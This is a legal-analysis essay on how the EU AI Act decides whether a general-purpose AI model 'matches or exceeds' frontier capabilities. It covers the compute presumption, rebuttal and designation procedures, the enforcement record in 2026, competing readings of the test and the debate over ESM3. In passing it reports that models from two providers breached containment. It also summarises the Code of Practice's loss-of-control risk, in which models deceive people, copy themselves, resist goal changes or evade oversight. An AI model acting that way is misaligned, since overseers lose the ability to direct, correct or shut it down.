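# What counts as matching or exceeding frontier capabilities under the EU AI Act

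## The legal test and the procedure in which it is applied

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and has been in force since 1 August 2024. Its Chapter V covers general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, which can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks and which other firms can build into their own products. Every provider of such a model must keep technical documentation, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Some of these models are classed as having "systemic risk", which the Act defines as a risk specific to the most capable models that can significantly affect the Union market or society and spread at scale. Their providers must also evaluate the model, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity,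 and they lose the exemptions for open-source releases. The European Commission, the Union's executive, has sole power to enforce these duties and does so through its AI Office.

### The definition

Whether a model belongs to the class depends mostly on how it compares with other models. Under Article 3(64), a model has "high-impact capabilities" if they "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models, and the same wording appears in the European Commission's online copy of Recital 111, one of the Act's introductory explanatory paragraphs. The definition sets no fixed score, so a model that met it one year could fall short the next without changing. The comparison is with capabilities "recorded" in other models, so someone must have measured those models first. The plural "models" also allows for a frontier made up of several models, each ahead in some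 capability.

Evaluators measure a model's capabilities mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark might be a few hundred mathematics problems with known answers, or a collection of faults in real software with automatic checks that show whether a model has repaired them. A model's scores across many domains make up its capability profile. Profiles tend to be high in some domains and low in others, and each of two models can outscore the other in some domains. The table below uses invented numbers to compare a candidate, the model being judged, with a reference, the advanced model it is judged against.

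| Domain | Reference model (%) | Candidate model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 80 | 88 |
| Programming | 75 | 74 |
| Biology | 70 | 61 |
| Long tasks on a computer | 60 | 35 |
| Average | 71.25 | 64.5 |

The Act does not specify how to compare models whose results differ across domains. The candidate here would match or exceed the most advanced models if a lead in one domain is enough, but not if it must match them in every domain. An official who averages the scores would have to decide whether a gap of 6.75 points is close, and the Act does not define that either.

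### Two routes into the class

Article 51 of the Act, in the Commission's consolidated text current to 27 July 2026, gives two routes by which a model can be classified as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. Under Article 51(1)(a), a model is in this class if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", including indicators and benchmarks. This route requires no decision by anyone, and on the Commission's reading the provider's duties begin as soon as the model has the capabilities.

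Article 51(1)(b) does need a decision. The Commission may find, on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts, that a model has capabilities *or an impact* equivalent to those in point (a). The "or" is important, because it allows the Commission to designate a model for its reach without any finding of parity. The criteria are in Annex XIII, whose opening points stand in Prighter's *Annex XIII*:

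- (a) the number of parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns in training;
- (b) the quality or size of the training data;
- (c) the computation spent on training, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time or energy;
- (d) the input and output modalities, such as text or images;
- (e) benchmarks and evaluations of capabilities, including autonomy, scalability and the tools the model can use;
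- (f) reach in the internal market, with a presumption of high impact at 10,000 registered business users in the Union;
- (g) the number of registered end users.

Only point (e) directly concerns measured capability. Points (a) to (c) describe what went into the model, and (f) and (g) concern the number of customers. The Annex does not weight the criteria.

Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), counting pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The provider can rebut this presumption, since training compute is only "one of the relevant approximations" for capability (Recital 111).

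### Notification

In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission explains how it will apply these articles. The Guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's client update, dates guidelines on general-purpose models to 18 July 2026 in one place and to 28 April 2026 in another. Both dates are probably mistakes, because the update describes the content of the 2025 text, and the Commission's page for the Guidelines, as it stood on 1 May 2026, gave 18 July 2025 as the publication date and showed no revision. A reissue in July 2026 remains possible, though nothing else points to one.

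The question of whether a model matches or exceeds frontier capabilities can first arise when its provider notifies the European Commission. *Article 52*, paragraph 1, requires the provider to do so "without delay and in any event within two weeks" once the model meets the condition in Article 51(1)(a), or once the provider knows that it will. The evidence at this stage is limited to the provider's estimate of training compute, to two significant figures, and a description of how it was made. Companies reserve computing capacity long before they use it, so the Commission expects them to make the estimate before the large pre-training run begins. A provider can therefore notify the Commission before there is a finished model to test.

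The rules leave a gap for models that reach the frontier with relatively little compute. Article 52(1) ties the duty to notify to high-impact capabilities, regardless of how the model acquired them. The Commission takes a narrower view in two footnotes to the Guidelines. Until it adopts a delegated act (a binding act by which it may change the thresholds and add benchmarks), only compute triggers the duty, through either the 10^25 threshold or a separate threshold for firms that modify an existing high-impact model. On that reading, a company that trains a model with 6 × 10^24 operations need not notify anyone, even if the model scores as well as the leaders. Yet under paragraph 27 of the same Guidelines, the model is in the systemic-risk class from the moment it has high-impact capabilities, with all the duties attached. The company itself would have to conclude that its model matches the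 leaders, against its own interest.

### Contesting the presumption

A provider that disputes the presumption for its model must do so in the notification. Article 52(2) allows it to present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, "exceptionally" and because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risks. Paragraphs 33 to 42 of the Guidelines explain how the Commission will handle such arguments.

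A provider can contest classification by showing that its model lacks high-impact capabilities. Systemic risks are by definition specific to those capabilities, so a model without them falls outside the class. Alternatively, the provider can concede the capabilities and argue that the model still poses no systemic risk, but the Commission has made this hard. It will not accept existing or planned safeguards as a reason to exclude a model, because in its view a model with safeguards still poses risks that the provider must keep assessing. Most disputes will probably be about whether the model matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced models.

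The burden of adducing evidence lies with the provider. The Commission asks for whatever the provider knows at the time of notification about the capabilities the model has or will have, and it counts actual or forecast benchmark results as evidence. A forecast might rest on a scaling analysis, which extrapolates from the scores of smaller models to those of a larger one. The Commission also "strongly" advises providers to add other information that bears on capability:

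- the model's architecture, number of parameters and modalities;
- the number of training examples, and how the provider selected and processed the data;
- the training techniques;
- the tools the model should be able to use and the length of text it should be able to handle.

The Commission asks whether the arguments are "manifestly calling into question" the presumption, a standard that resembles Article 3(5) of the Digital Markets Act, the EU's 2022 law on large online platforms. If the comparison is unclear, the provider therefore fails to rebut the presumption.

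Paragraph 38 sets no fixed level of capability that a provider must show its model falls short of. The Commission expects this level to change as capabilities increase and risks evolve, and it treats having high-impact capabilities as equivalent to being "amongst" the most advanced models. This interpretation of the Act is helpful because it implies a group of models rather than a single leader, so a provider cannot succeed merely by showing that one rival is better. The Commission does not say how wide the group is.

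Under paragraph 39, the Commission will consider how far a model's training compute exceeds the threshold when judging whether the model is among the most advanced, along with benchmark scores and anything else that influences capability. A provider whose model used 1.1 × 10^25 operations therefore has an easier case to make than one whose model used 2 × 10^26, even if their benchmark results are identical. A provider could fairly object that this counts compute twice, first to raise the presumption and then to defend it. The counterargument is that benchmarks cover only part of what a model can do, and that compute may be better evidence than a forecast score when the model is unfinished. This argument is weaker once the model exists and outsiders can test it.

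Paragraph 39 refers to the most advanced models "at the time of notification", but the notified model may be months from completion. Read literally, this means the Commission will compare the capabilities that model is expected to have on completion with those its rivals have when it is notified. If the frontier advances in the meantime, this comparison will overstate the model's chance of matching the frontier at release.

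The Commission accepts or rejects the provider's arguments in a reasoned decision. Before a rejection, the provider has the right to see the draft decision, respond to it and access the file. Rejection confirms that the provider has owed the full duties since the model met the condition, and contesting does not suspend them. Acceptance frees the provider from those duties only from the day it learns of the decision. Even after acceptance, the provider has to notify again if the facts change substantially or if the information behind the decision turns out to be seriously incomplete, incorrect or misleading, and the Commission may still designate the model later under Annex XIII.

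### Designation and reassessment

In a designation, the Commission rather than the provider has to make the case. It can act on its own initiative under Article 52(4), using the Annex XIII criteria, or under Article 52(1) when a provider should have notified it and did not. Under Article 52(4), the provider's duties start when it learns of the decision, whereas under Article 52(1) they apply retroactively from the moment the model met the condition, and the Commission may also impose a fine.

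The scientific panel can also supply evidence by sending the AI Office a qualified alert. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, it may do so when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or meets the conditions of Article 51. An alert must describe the relevant facts and give reasons, and may include information the panel has gathered itself. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) requires at least a simple majority of the members, which is 31 for a panel of 60. Oddly, Article 52(4) mentions only alerts about concrete risk, under Article 90(1)(a), and omits alerts that a model meets Article 51. This should make little difference in practice, since the Commission can always designate a model without an alert.

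Six months after a designation under Article 52(4), the provider may ask the Commission to reassess it, and if the Commission maintains the designation, the provider may ask again after another six months. The burden is back on the provider, which must give "objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation decision". An advance in the frontier would seem to be such a reason for a model designated on its capabilities, but it would not help much for one designated on its number of users. Article 52(5) gives this right only to providers of designated models. A provider whose model was classified through the compute presumption, and whose arguments against classification failed or were never made, has no equivalent right to ask for reassessment once newer models have surpassed its own.

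### Where enforcement stood in late 2026

Nobody seems to have tested the definition yet. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts "when necessary" to keep the thresholds in line with the state of the art and to supplement the benchmarks and indicators. The consolidated text of July 2026 still has the original 10^25 figure and names no benchmark, and the Commission appears to have adopted no delegated act between then and the end of November. Some preparatory work has been done. MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* reported six studies from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research arm, and an external study for the Centre by Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) proposes a method for identifying high-impact capabilities.

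Article 52(6) also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. No such list appears to be public, nor does any designation or any decision on a provider's rebuttal. The absence of published rebuttal decisions is weak evidence that none exist, because Article 52 does not require the Commission to publish them, and a successful rebuttal would show only as a model's absence from the unpublished list.

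The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, though according to Mayer Brown, providers of models that reached the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. By then the AI Office had appointed a Lead Scientific Adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, and the scientific panel had held its first meeting, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The first formal requests for information went out on 29 August. Mondaq, a legal news service, described two batches. One covered safety, security, external evaluations and monitoring, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. In the autumn the AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had breached containment, including questions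 from the panel, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The reported requests all concerned how providers behave, not whether a model belongs in the systemic-risk class.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter from three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain. The groups argue that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, so the EU should build the capacity to check claims about compute use and evaluation results.

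The Commission can do some of that checking under Article 91 of the Act, which lets it demand a provider's documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. The panel may also ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its own tasks, which include advising on classification, according to the Commission's page on the panel. A provider that gives false, incomplete or misleading answers can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

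If the information it has is not enough, the AI Office can test the model itself. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the practical terms, and has been in force since 10 August according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page. The AI Office can demand as much access as the provider's own staff have, including programming interfaces, source code, model weights, hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and alter the system's state while it runs. The Commission may set minimum connection speeds and have the provider switch off logging so that the provider cannot watch the test. It may also appoint outside experts to run the evaluation, after considering, among other things, their contracts with any provider over the previous 12 months.

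It is less clear whether the AI Office may use this access to settle a dispute about parity. The European Commission's *Article 92* gives two grounds for an evaluation, which are to assess a provider's compliance when information requests were insufficient and to investigate the systemic risks of models already in the class. Neither ground mentions classification. The Commission's best argument rests on Article 90. After an alert that a model meets Article 51, the Commission may exercise the powers in that part of the Act "for the purpose of assessing the matter", which in this case is classification. It could also argue that it cannot know whether a provider is neglecting its systemic-risk duties without knowing whether the model is in the class. A provider would answer that the two grounds in Article 92 are exhaustive, and that evaluating "compliance" with duties that may not apply assumes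 the model is in the class. The Court of Justice has not had to decide the question.

Even on a generous reading, these powers cover only half the comparison. A finding of parity also needs scores for the reference model, which usually belongs to a competitor. A request for access has to state its purpose, and it would be awkward to say that the purpose is to test one company's model in order to classify another's. The AI Office might do better to use published scores or the access any paying customer gets. A contesting provider has the same problem, because it can test its own model thoroughly but can assess its rivals' models only through published scores and ordinary customer access.

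### What the definition leaves open

Anyone who wants to apply "match or exceed" to a real model, such as the candidate in the table, has to answer these questions first:

1. Is a lead in one domain enough, or in one modality such as video?
2. Should the comparison cover general ability, or the abilities that make a model dangerous? Recital 111 wants benchmarks to be "strong predictors" of generality, capabilities and systemic risk all at once.
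3. Which benchmarks still separate the leading models from the rest?
4. How hard must the tester work to draw out a model's best performance, with better prompts, tools and software around it?
5. How much computation may a model spend while it answers?
6. How does a table of many scores become one judgement?
7. How large are the errors in the scores? The one-point gap in programming might reverse on a second run.
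8. How far behind can a model be and still "match", and who loses when the evidence cannot decide?
9. How closely would the EU courts check the Commission's answers?

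## Whether frontier performance in one domain or modality is enough

The candidate in the earlier table beat the reference model by eight points in mathematics and trailed it by 25 points on long computer tasks. An official who has to classify it must first decide what "match or exceed" requires of such an uneven model. There are three plausible readings:

- On a *single-capability* reading, a model qualifies if it reaches the frontier in any one capability, as the candidate does in mathematics.
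- On an *overall* reading, a model qualifies if its general level across domains reaches that of the most advanced models. The strictest version demands a match in every domain.
- On a *range* reading, a model qualifies if it reaches the frontier in enough different capabilities, even if it lags in others. The candidate leads in mathematics and is one point behind in programming, so someone has to say whether two domains out of four are enough.

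### The wording

The best argument for the single-capability reading is grammatical. A surgeon can have skills that match those of the best in the country even if not all her skills do, and a model might likewise "have" capabilities that match the leaders' if only some of its capabilities do. Two details of the wording count weakly against this reading. The plural makes one capability an awkward minimum, but EU drafters often use plurals loosely. Also, "*the* capabilities recorded in the most advanced models" sounds like a set, which a model would not ordinarily match by matching one member. However, in its Guidelines the European Commission puts quotation marks around a version of the definition that reads "those recorded in the most advanced models", without the second "capabilities".

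The Act compares a model with the capabilities "recorded in" the most advanced general-purpose models, so an assessor has to identify those models before looking up what they can do. A specialist chess program's record therefore does not count toward the frontier. "Most advanced" also describes a model as a whole, so the assessor needs some overall ranking of models before comparing capabilities.

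The same words are a problem for the single-capability reading when nobody has recorded a capability in the leading models. If those models cannot do a task at all, a model that does it modestly well exceeds them. The European Commission's *General FAQ* omits "recorded" when it paraphrases the test as matching or exceeding the capabilities "of the most advanced models", but a paraphrase cannot change the definition.

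The Commission's explanations favour judging the model as a whole. The Guidelines refer to models "amongst" the most advanced, and the Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, likewise describes the class as models among the most advanced at a given time, together with others of equivalent impact. A model that matches the leaders at translating Icelandic but does everything else badly is not one of the most advanced models in any ordinary sense.

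### Why the extremes fail

If a model had to match the best result in every domain, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would have been excluded in September 2026 by its score on either of two benchmarks. Astra was OpenAI's flagship at the time, and any sensible list of the most advanced models would include it. Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of very hard questions that specialists wrote across many academic subjects. With tools allowed, Astra scored 57.2% on it and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests whether a model can complete tasks by typing commands into a computer, Astra scored 57.9% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4%.

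If a model had to match the best score in every domain, it might have to match several different models at once, a combination no company has built. Suppose five models are equally strong and chance decides which one leads in each of eight domains. The probability that one model leads in all eight is 5 × (1/5)^8, or 1 in 78,125. Real models' strengths are correlated, so the actual probability is higher, but it falls with every domain added. With enough domains, no model would qualify, and the Act's duties for models with systemic risk would apply to nobody.

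Allowing small shortfalls does not solve this. Astra trailed by 7.8 and 8.5 points, so a tolerance of nine points would let it pass on these two benchmarks. But for a leading model to pass an every-domain rule, the tolerance must be as wide as that model's largest gap in any domain, and a tolerance that wide would also admit models that are moderately worse at everything.

If one domain were enough, far too many models would qualify. A weaker model with a 5% chance of matching the leaders in any given domain, through specialised training, a lucky run or an easy test, would have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of matching them in at least one of 20 independent domains. Old benchmarks make this worse, because small models now score about as well as the largest on tests such as grade-school arithmetic. The list of domains also has no natural end, so an assessor could keep adding narrow ones until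 almost any competent model matched the leaders in one.

The procedure for contesting the presumption also supports a test somewhere between the single-capability and every-domain readings. On the single-capability reading, a provider would have to show that its model trails the leaders in every capability, which is close to impossible, so the right to contest would be of little use. On the every-domain reading, any provider could succeed by producing one benchmark on which its model trailed, so the presumption would have little effect.

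### Purpose and structure

Recital 111 mostly supports a broad comparison. Under it, systemic risks result from "particularly high capabilities", and the tools and benchmarks for assessing high-impact capabilities should be strong predictors of generality. A lead in one domain is a poor predictor of generality. The recital also refers to the "full range of capabilities in a model", which people may understand better once the model is on the market.

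The strongest support for the single-capability reading comes from Recital 110 of the AI Act, because many of the risks it lists depend on particular abilities. These risks include lower barriers to developing chemical or biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, control of physical systems, and models that copy themselves or train other models. A model can help an attacker break into a hospital's network even if it gives poor legal advice, so a rule that averaged its security and legal skills could overlook the risk that justifies regulating it. This argument applies only to dangerous capabilities, so it doesn't support counting a model whose single strength is translation.

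Membership under point (a) of Article 51 is automatic, so a provider should be able to predict it, which is hard if one unexpected score can trigger it. Point (b) offers a second route, designation by the Commission, for which Recital 111 calls for an "overall assessment" of the Annex XIII criteria. The Commission can therefore give weight to one alarming ability without making every model with one good score a member of the class.

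The compute presumption also fits this division, since the amount of training compute is a rough guide to general ability but shows little about any particular skill. The Commission's *General FAQ* calls the whole capability route the "compute threshold condition", which suggests that the Commission thinks of this route as a test of general advancement. The label is too narrow, though, because a model below the threshold can still have high-impact capabilities.

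On balance, the range reading fits the Act's text and purpose best. It gives the plural "capabilities" its ordinary meaning, keeps leading models with uneven results, such as Astra, in the class, and does not require an assessor to treat a strong result in one field as cancelling a weak one in another. The overall reading is a reasonable alternative and is easier to administer, particularly if a single index summarises performance. But under it, a model could fall below the line on its average while equalling the leaders in most of the fields that matter. The range reading also has a drawback, since someone must decide how many capabilities are enough and the Act gives no number.

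### Models that are not general-purpose at all

These readings apply only to general-purpose models. A specialised model can be the best in the world at its task and still fall outside Chapter V, because Article 3(63) requires "significant generality" and competence in a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act defines neither requirement precisely.

Under the indicative criterion in the European Commission's Guidelines, a model should count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video. That much compute is typical for a model with a billion parameters trained on a large amount of data. The Commission chose language because models use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and in its view no other modality confers such a wide range of capabilities.

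The criterion is only a starting point. A model that meets it but has a narrow range is not general-purpose, and a model that misses it but has a wide range is. The Commission's examples, all of models trained with 10^24 operations, show how this works:

| Trained specifically for | Meets the indicative criterion? | General-purpose if competent only at that narrow set of tasks? |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing speech | Yes, it generates text | No |
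| Reading text aloud | Yes, it generates speech | No |
| Making music from prompts and lyrics | Yes, it generates sung words | No |
| Sharpening or repairing images | Yes, according to the Commission | No |
| Playing chess or video games | No | No |
| Modelling weather or physical systems | No | No |

The criterion as written covers models that turn *text* into images, so the image examples do not quite fit it. A model that sharpens a photograph starts from an image. The result is the same either way because it depends on the narrow range of tasks.

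Models that generate images or video from text are a harder case. The Commission accepts that they typically have a narrower range of capabilities than language models, but says they "may nevertheless" be general-purpose because they can produce many kinds of visual output for many tasks. A leading video model can therefore qualify as general-purpose even though it cannot solve an equation or write a program. It is then compared with "the most advanced general-purpose AI models", most of which are language models.

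The gate removes the oddest results of the single-capability reading, such as classifying a chess program as a model with systemic risk. But it requires only competence across many tasks, so a mediocre chatbot with one outstanding skill still passes.

### Separate frontiers for separate modalities

Point (d) of Annex XIII suggests that a video model should be compared with other video models. As the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, the point covers a model's input and output modalities, with language models and image generators among its examples, and the "thresholds for determining high-impact capabilities for each modality" at the state of the art. It also covers the particular kind of data the model takes in or produces, such as biological sequences.

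A regulator could make a good argument that frontier performance in one modality is enough. "High-impact capabilities" is the Act's defined term, and the annex implies that each modality has its own threshold for it. On that view, text, images and video each have their own frontier, and a model at any of them has high-impact capabilities. Recital 110 also includes "novel or combined modalities" among the factors that influence systemic risk, and some of the risks it lists, such as disinformation, do not depend on skill with text alone.

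Annex XIII is difficult to rely on here for two reasons. It applies to designation under Article 51(1)(b), whereas the definition in Article 3(64) refers to the most advanced general-purpose models without dividing them by modality. Separate thresholds for each modality also do not seem to exist. The only numerical threshold for capability in Article 51 is 10^25 operations, which applies to every general-purpose model whatever it produces.

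The choice of comparison matters most for a video model above that figure, because the presumption applies to it and its provider would want to contest the classification. If the comparison is with language models, any provider of a pure video model can point out that its model does no mathematics, law or programming. The provider of the leading video model could not use that argument if the comparison were with other video models. The Commission would have a stronger case for designating a leading video model under point (d) than for reading a separate video frontier into the definition. It could also set thresholds for each modality in a delegated act, so that providers would know the comparison in advance.

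The annex covers modalities but not subjects within a modality. Point (d) does not create a separate frontier for biology or programming, both of which a language model handles as text. Point (e), on benchmarks and evaluations, makes breadth relevant because it includes the number of tasks a model can do without additional training.

### The argument about ESM3

The reference to biological sequences has prompted the most developed argument for treating a specialist model as one with systemic risk. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines a family of protein models from the company EvolutionaryScale. ESM3 learns patterns in proteins much as a language model learns patterns in text. Given part of a protein's sequence, its three-dimensional structure or keywords for its function, it predicts the missing parts. The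 smallest of the three versions has 1.4 billion parameters and is free to download for research. The larger two, with 7 billion and 98 billion parameters, are available only through the company's filtered service.

Their argument runs as follows:

1. ESM3 is general within biology. It generates new sequences, predicts structures, works back from a structure to a sequence, labels functions and supports repeated rounds of design, and other software can build on its output. Recital 98 of the Act treats models with at least a billion parameters, trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data, as general.
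2. It has state-of-the-art capability, since peer-reviewed work presents it as a frontier model for protein design.
3. It could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier, in their judgement. These are design, learning from tests, building and weaponisation.
4. The Commission could therefore designate it under Article 51(1)(b), although its training compute is below 10^25 operations.

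Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3, mainly because the Guidelines tie generality to language and ESM3 neither reads nor writes human language. ESM3 also nearly fits the Guidelines' exclusion of narrow models of "physical systems". They do not claim that ESM3 is in the class today, but they want the Commission to designate it and to revise the Guidelines, for instance by accepting generality within a specialised domain.

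The Guidelines do not bind the courts, so this obstacle is not final. The Act's text is a bigger one. Recital 99's examples of flexible content are text, audio, images and video, and five kinds of protein task may not be a "wide range". *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes another test of generality, by Burden and colleagues, which looks for four broad abilities: attention and search, comprehension and compositional expression, conceptualisation with learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. Most of these would be hard to demonstrate in a protein model in any form that an assessor of language models would recognise.

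Annex XIII's mention of biological sequences is the best reply, because it shows that legislators had such inputs and outputs in mind. But it does not show that a model limited to sequences is general-purpose, since the wording fits a language model that can also read and write genetic sequences equally well.

The 1.07 × 10^24 operations that Qureshi and colleagues give for the smallest version probably belong to the largest. That figure is about ten times the Commission's indicative threshold of 10^23 for general-purpose models. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter for each token, the small unit of data a model processes. With the 771 billion tokens they report, a version with 1.4 billion parameters would need about 6.5 × 10^21 operations, far below the threshold. A version with 98 billion parameters would need about 4.5 × 10^23, which is much closer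 to the reported figure. If the figure does belong to the largest version, the downloadable version that worries them most fails the compute half of the criterion as well as the language half.

Even if ESM3 qualified as a general-purpose model, the argument by Qureshi and colleagues would be incomplete. They treat the help it could give an attacker as its high-impact capabilities, but the Act defines such capabilities by comparison with the most advanced general-purpose models. They could answer that ESM3 outperforms every recorded chatbot result in protein design. That answer relies on the single-capability reading and shares its problems, although designation would at least apply that reading to only one model at a time.

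The evidence of danger is also disputed. Qureshi and colleagues cite Peppin and others, who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk, and they describe their own ratings as subjective and untested. Qureshi and colleagues may well be right that someone should regulate such models. One of their proposals would remove the obstacle by amending Article 51 so that the Commission could designate a model whether or not it is general-purpose. Under the present text, ESM3 is probably outside the class.

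### A general model that leads only in coding or cyber tasks

A model that specialises in coding is a more likely source of disputes, because it can qualify as a general-purpose model. Suppose a company trains a model mainly on code, with enough ordinary text for it to answer questions, summarise documents and write letters competently. The model matches the leaders at programming but is well behind them at everything else. The Guidelines count code as text, so the model generates language. The Commission also accepts, in its 2024 questions and answers, that a model can be particularly good at one task and still be general-purpose.

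A model that reaches the frontier only in programming qualifies if one capability is enough, and probably fails if the test is overall performance. If the test is the share of domains in which the model reaches the frontier, the result depends on how the assessor divides them. With six domains, including programming, the model reaches the frontier in one of six, or 17%. If the assessor splits programming into writing code, repairing faults, working in a terminal and testing security, the model reaches it in four of nine, or 44%. A rule that required a third of the domains would fail the model under the first division and pass it under the second. The assessor should therefore fix the domains before seeing the scores, and should group tests that mostly measure the same skill.

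Under the Guidelines, a provider's further development of its own model after the large pre-training run, including fine-tuning for specialisation, belongs to the lifecycle of the same model. If a company sells a general model and a coding version of it, an assessor could therefore credit one model with the programming score of the coding version and the general scores of the other. The Commission regards the two versions as stages of one model, and a customer can use both, which answers the objection a provider might raise that no version it sells has that combined profile.

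Designation under Article 51(1)(b) requires "capabilities or an impact equivalent to those set out in point (a)", so the question of whether one capability is enough also arises there, in a slightly softer form. Recital 111 suggests a lower bar. It refers to capabilities equivalent to those "captured by the set threshold", which could mean those of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, not only the current leaders. However, a recital cannot override an article. Impact is not clearly a better ground for designating a dangerous specialist model, because Annex XIII links high impact to reach in the internal market, and a hacking model with 200 customers has little reach.

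The Commission's strongest case for designating a model based on one domain would be a model that leads in offensive cyber tasks. Recital 110 lists that risk, Annex XIII includes capability evaluations, and the overall assessment lets the Commission consider autonomy and access to tools alongside the scores. The scientific panel may help, since the European Commission reported that the panel discussed initial work on cyber risk at its November 2026 meeting. Designation is also fairer than automatic classification for a model whose other abilities are ordinary, because the provider's duties do not apply to the period before the decision. However, designation takes time, and if the company releases the model's weights before the Commission decides, users will keep their copies whatever it decides.

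## General ability or hazardous ability as the basis of comparison

An assessor needs a list of domains to count those in which a model reaches the frontier, and the Act does not supply one. The assessor could list broad abilities such as reasoning, knowledge and coding, because the definition concerns how advanced a model is. Or the assessor could list abilities that would help someone make a biological weapon or shut down a power grid, because those are the reason for the extra duties.

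The basis of comparison can determine which models fall in the systemic-risk class. Suppose the most advanced models score 80 on an index of general ability and 60 on a set of tests of hazardous ability. Model P scores 79 and 20, because its developer removed most texts on virology and computer security from the training data. Model Q, whose developer trained it heavily on security work, scores 60 and 62. Only P would be in the class under a comparison of general ability, and only Q under a comparison of hazardous ability.

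### The Code's list of hazards

Anyone who prefers hazardous ability needs a list of hazards. The most detailed one is in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), part of a voluntary code that independent experts drafted to help providers comply with the Act. Signatories must always assess four "specified systemic risks":

- *Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear*: the model makes it much easier for malicious actors to develop, acquire or use such weapons, or makes the resulting attacks much worse.
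- *Loss of control*: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, for instance because it deceives them, copies itself or resists changes to its goals.
- *Cyber offence*: the model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, including on critical infrastructure, for example by finding vulnerabilities and writing the code to exploit them.
- *Harmful manipulation*: the model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

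The drafters wrote this list for providers whose models are already in the class, and it determines which risks those providers must assess. Using it to decide which models belong in the class would give it a new purpose.

The choice of hazards is also contested. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, object that the four risks almost entirely leave out fundamental rights, although the Code includes those rights in its five broad types of risk. Recital 110, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, also covers harmful bias arising from models. Bias fits badly into a comparison of capabilities, though, because being as biased as the leading models does not make a model as capable.

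General and hazardous ability also overlap. An appendix to the Code lists 14 capabilities as possible sources of systemic risk. Some are plainly hazardous, such as offensive cyber skills or evading human oversight. It also lists learning new tasks, planning over long periods, using tools and handling several modalities, which developers of general benchmarks try to measure too.

### Reasons to compare general ability

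Article 3(64) refers to the most advanced general-purpose models and does not mention hazards. People ordinarily call a model advanced because of what it can do, whether or not those abilities are dangerous. The JRC proposal by Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren accordingly selects measures of general capability.

The word "recorded" also favours general benchmarks, because developers publish far more results for them. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the public documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google. All five reported scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, but only OpenAI and Anthropic reported tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Companies also have outside evaluators run specialised tests, often confidentially.

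A provider that wants to know whether its model matches the frontier in hazardous ability may therefore have nothing to compare it with. The AI Office could know where the frontier lies, since signatories of the Code must, on request, give it detailed descriptions of their evaluations, including the results. This imbalance would be unfair to a provider that has to classify its own model and bears the burden of rebutting the presumption.

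### Reasons to compare hazardous ability

The textual argument for hazard tests starts from Article 3(65), which defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. If systemic risks come from these capabilities, only capabilities that can cause such risks should count towards a match. Skill at translating poetry should not count, because it cannot cause them.

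This argument reverses the definition in Article 3(65), which implies that every systemic risk comes from high-impact capabilities, not that every high-impact capability creates a systemic risk. An assessor can apply the two definitions in order, first identifying the models at the frontier and then the risks their capabilities create. The wording therefore fits a comparison of general ability.

The argument from purpose is stronger. If the legislators were concerned about weapons and cyberattacks, a test that leaves out model Q misses one of their main targets. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter gave this view some support in a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They saw the core of the definition as the requirement that the risk be specific to frontier capabilities, and they wanted the Commission to say that the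 duties apply only to such risks. They had assumed that about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. But they were arguing for keeping the class small, and a demanding comparison of general ability could also do that.

An assessor who uses hazard tests has to decide what "specific to" means. Hacker and colleagues consider three interpretations:

- The *category* of risk must be specific to advanced models. This would exclude almost everything, because older models can also give some help with cyberattacks or disinformation.
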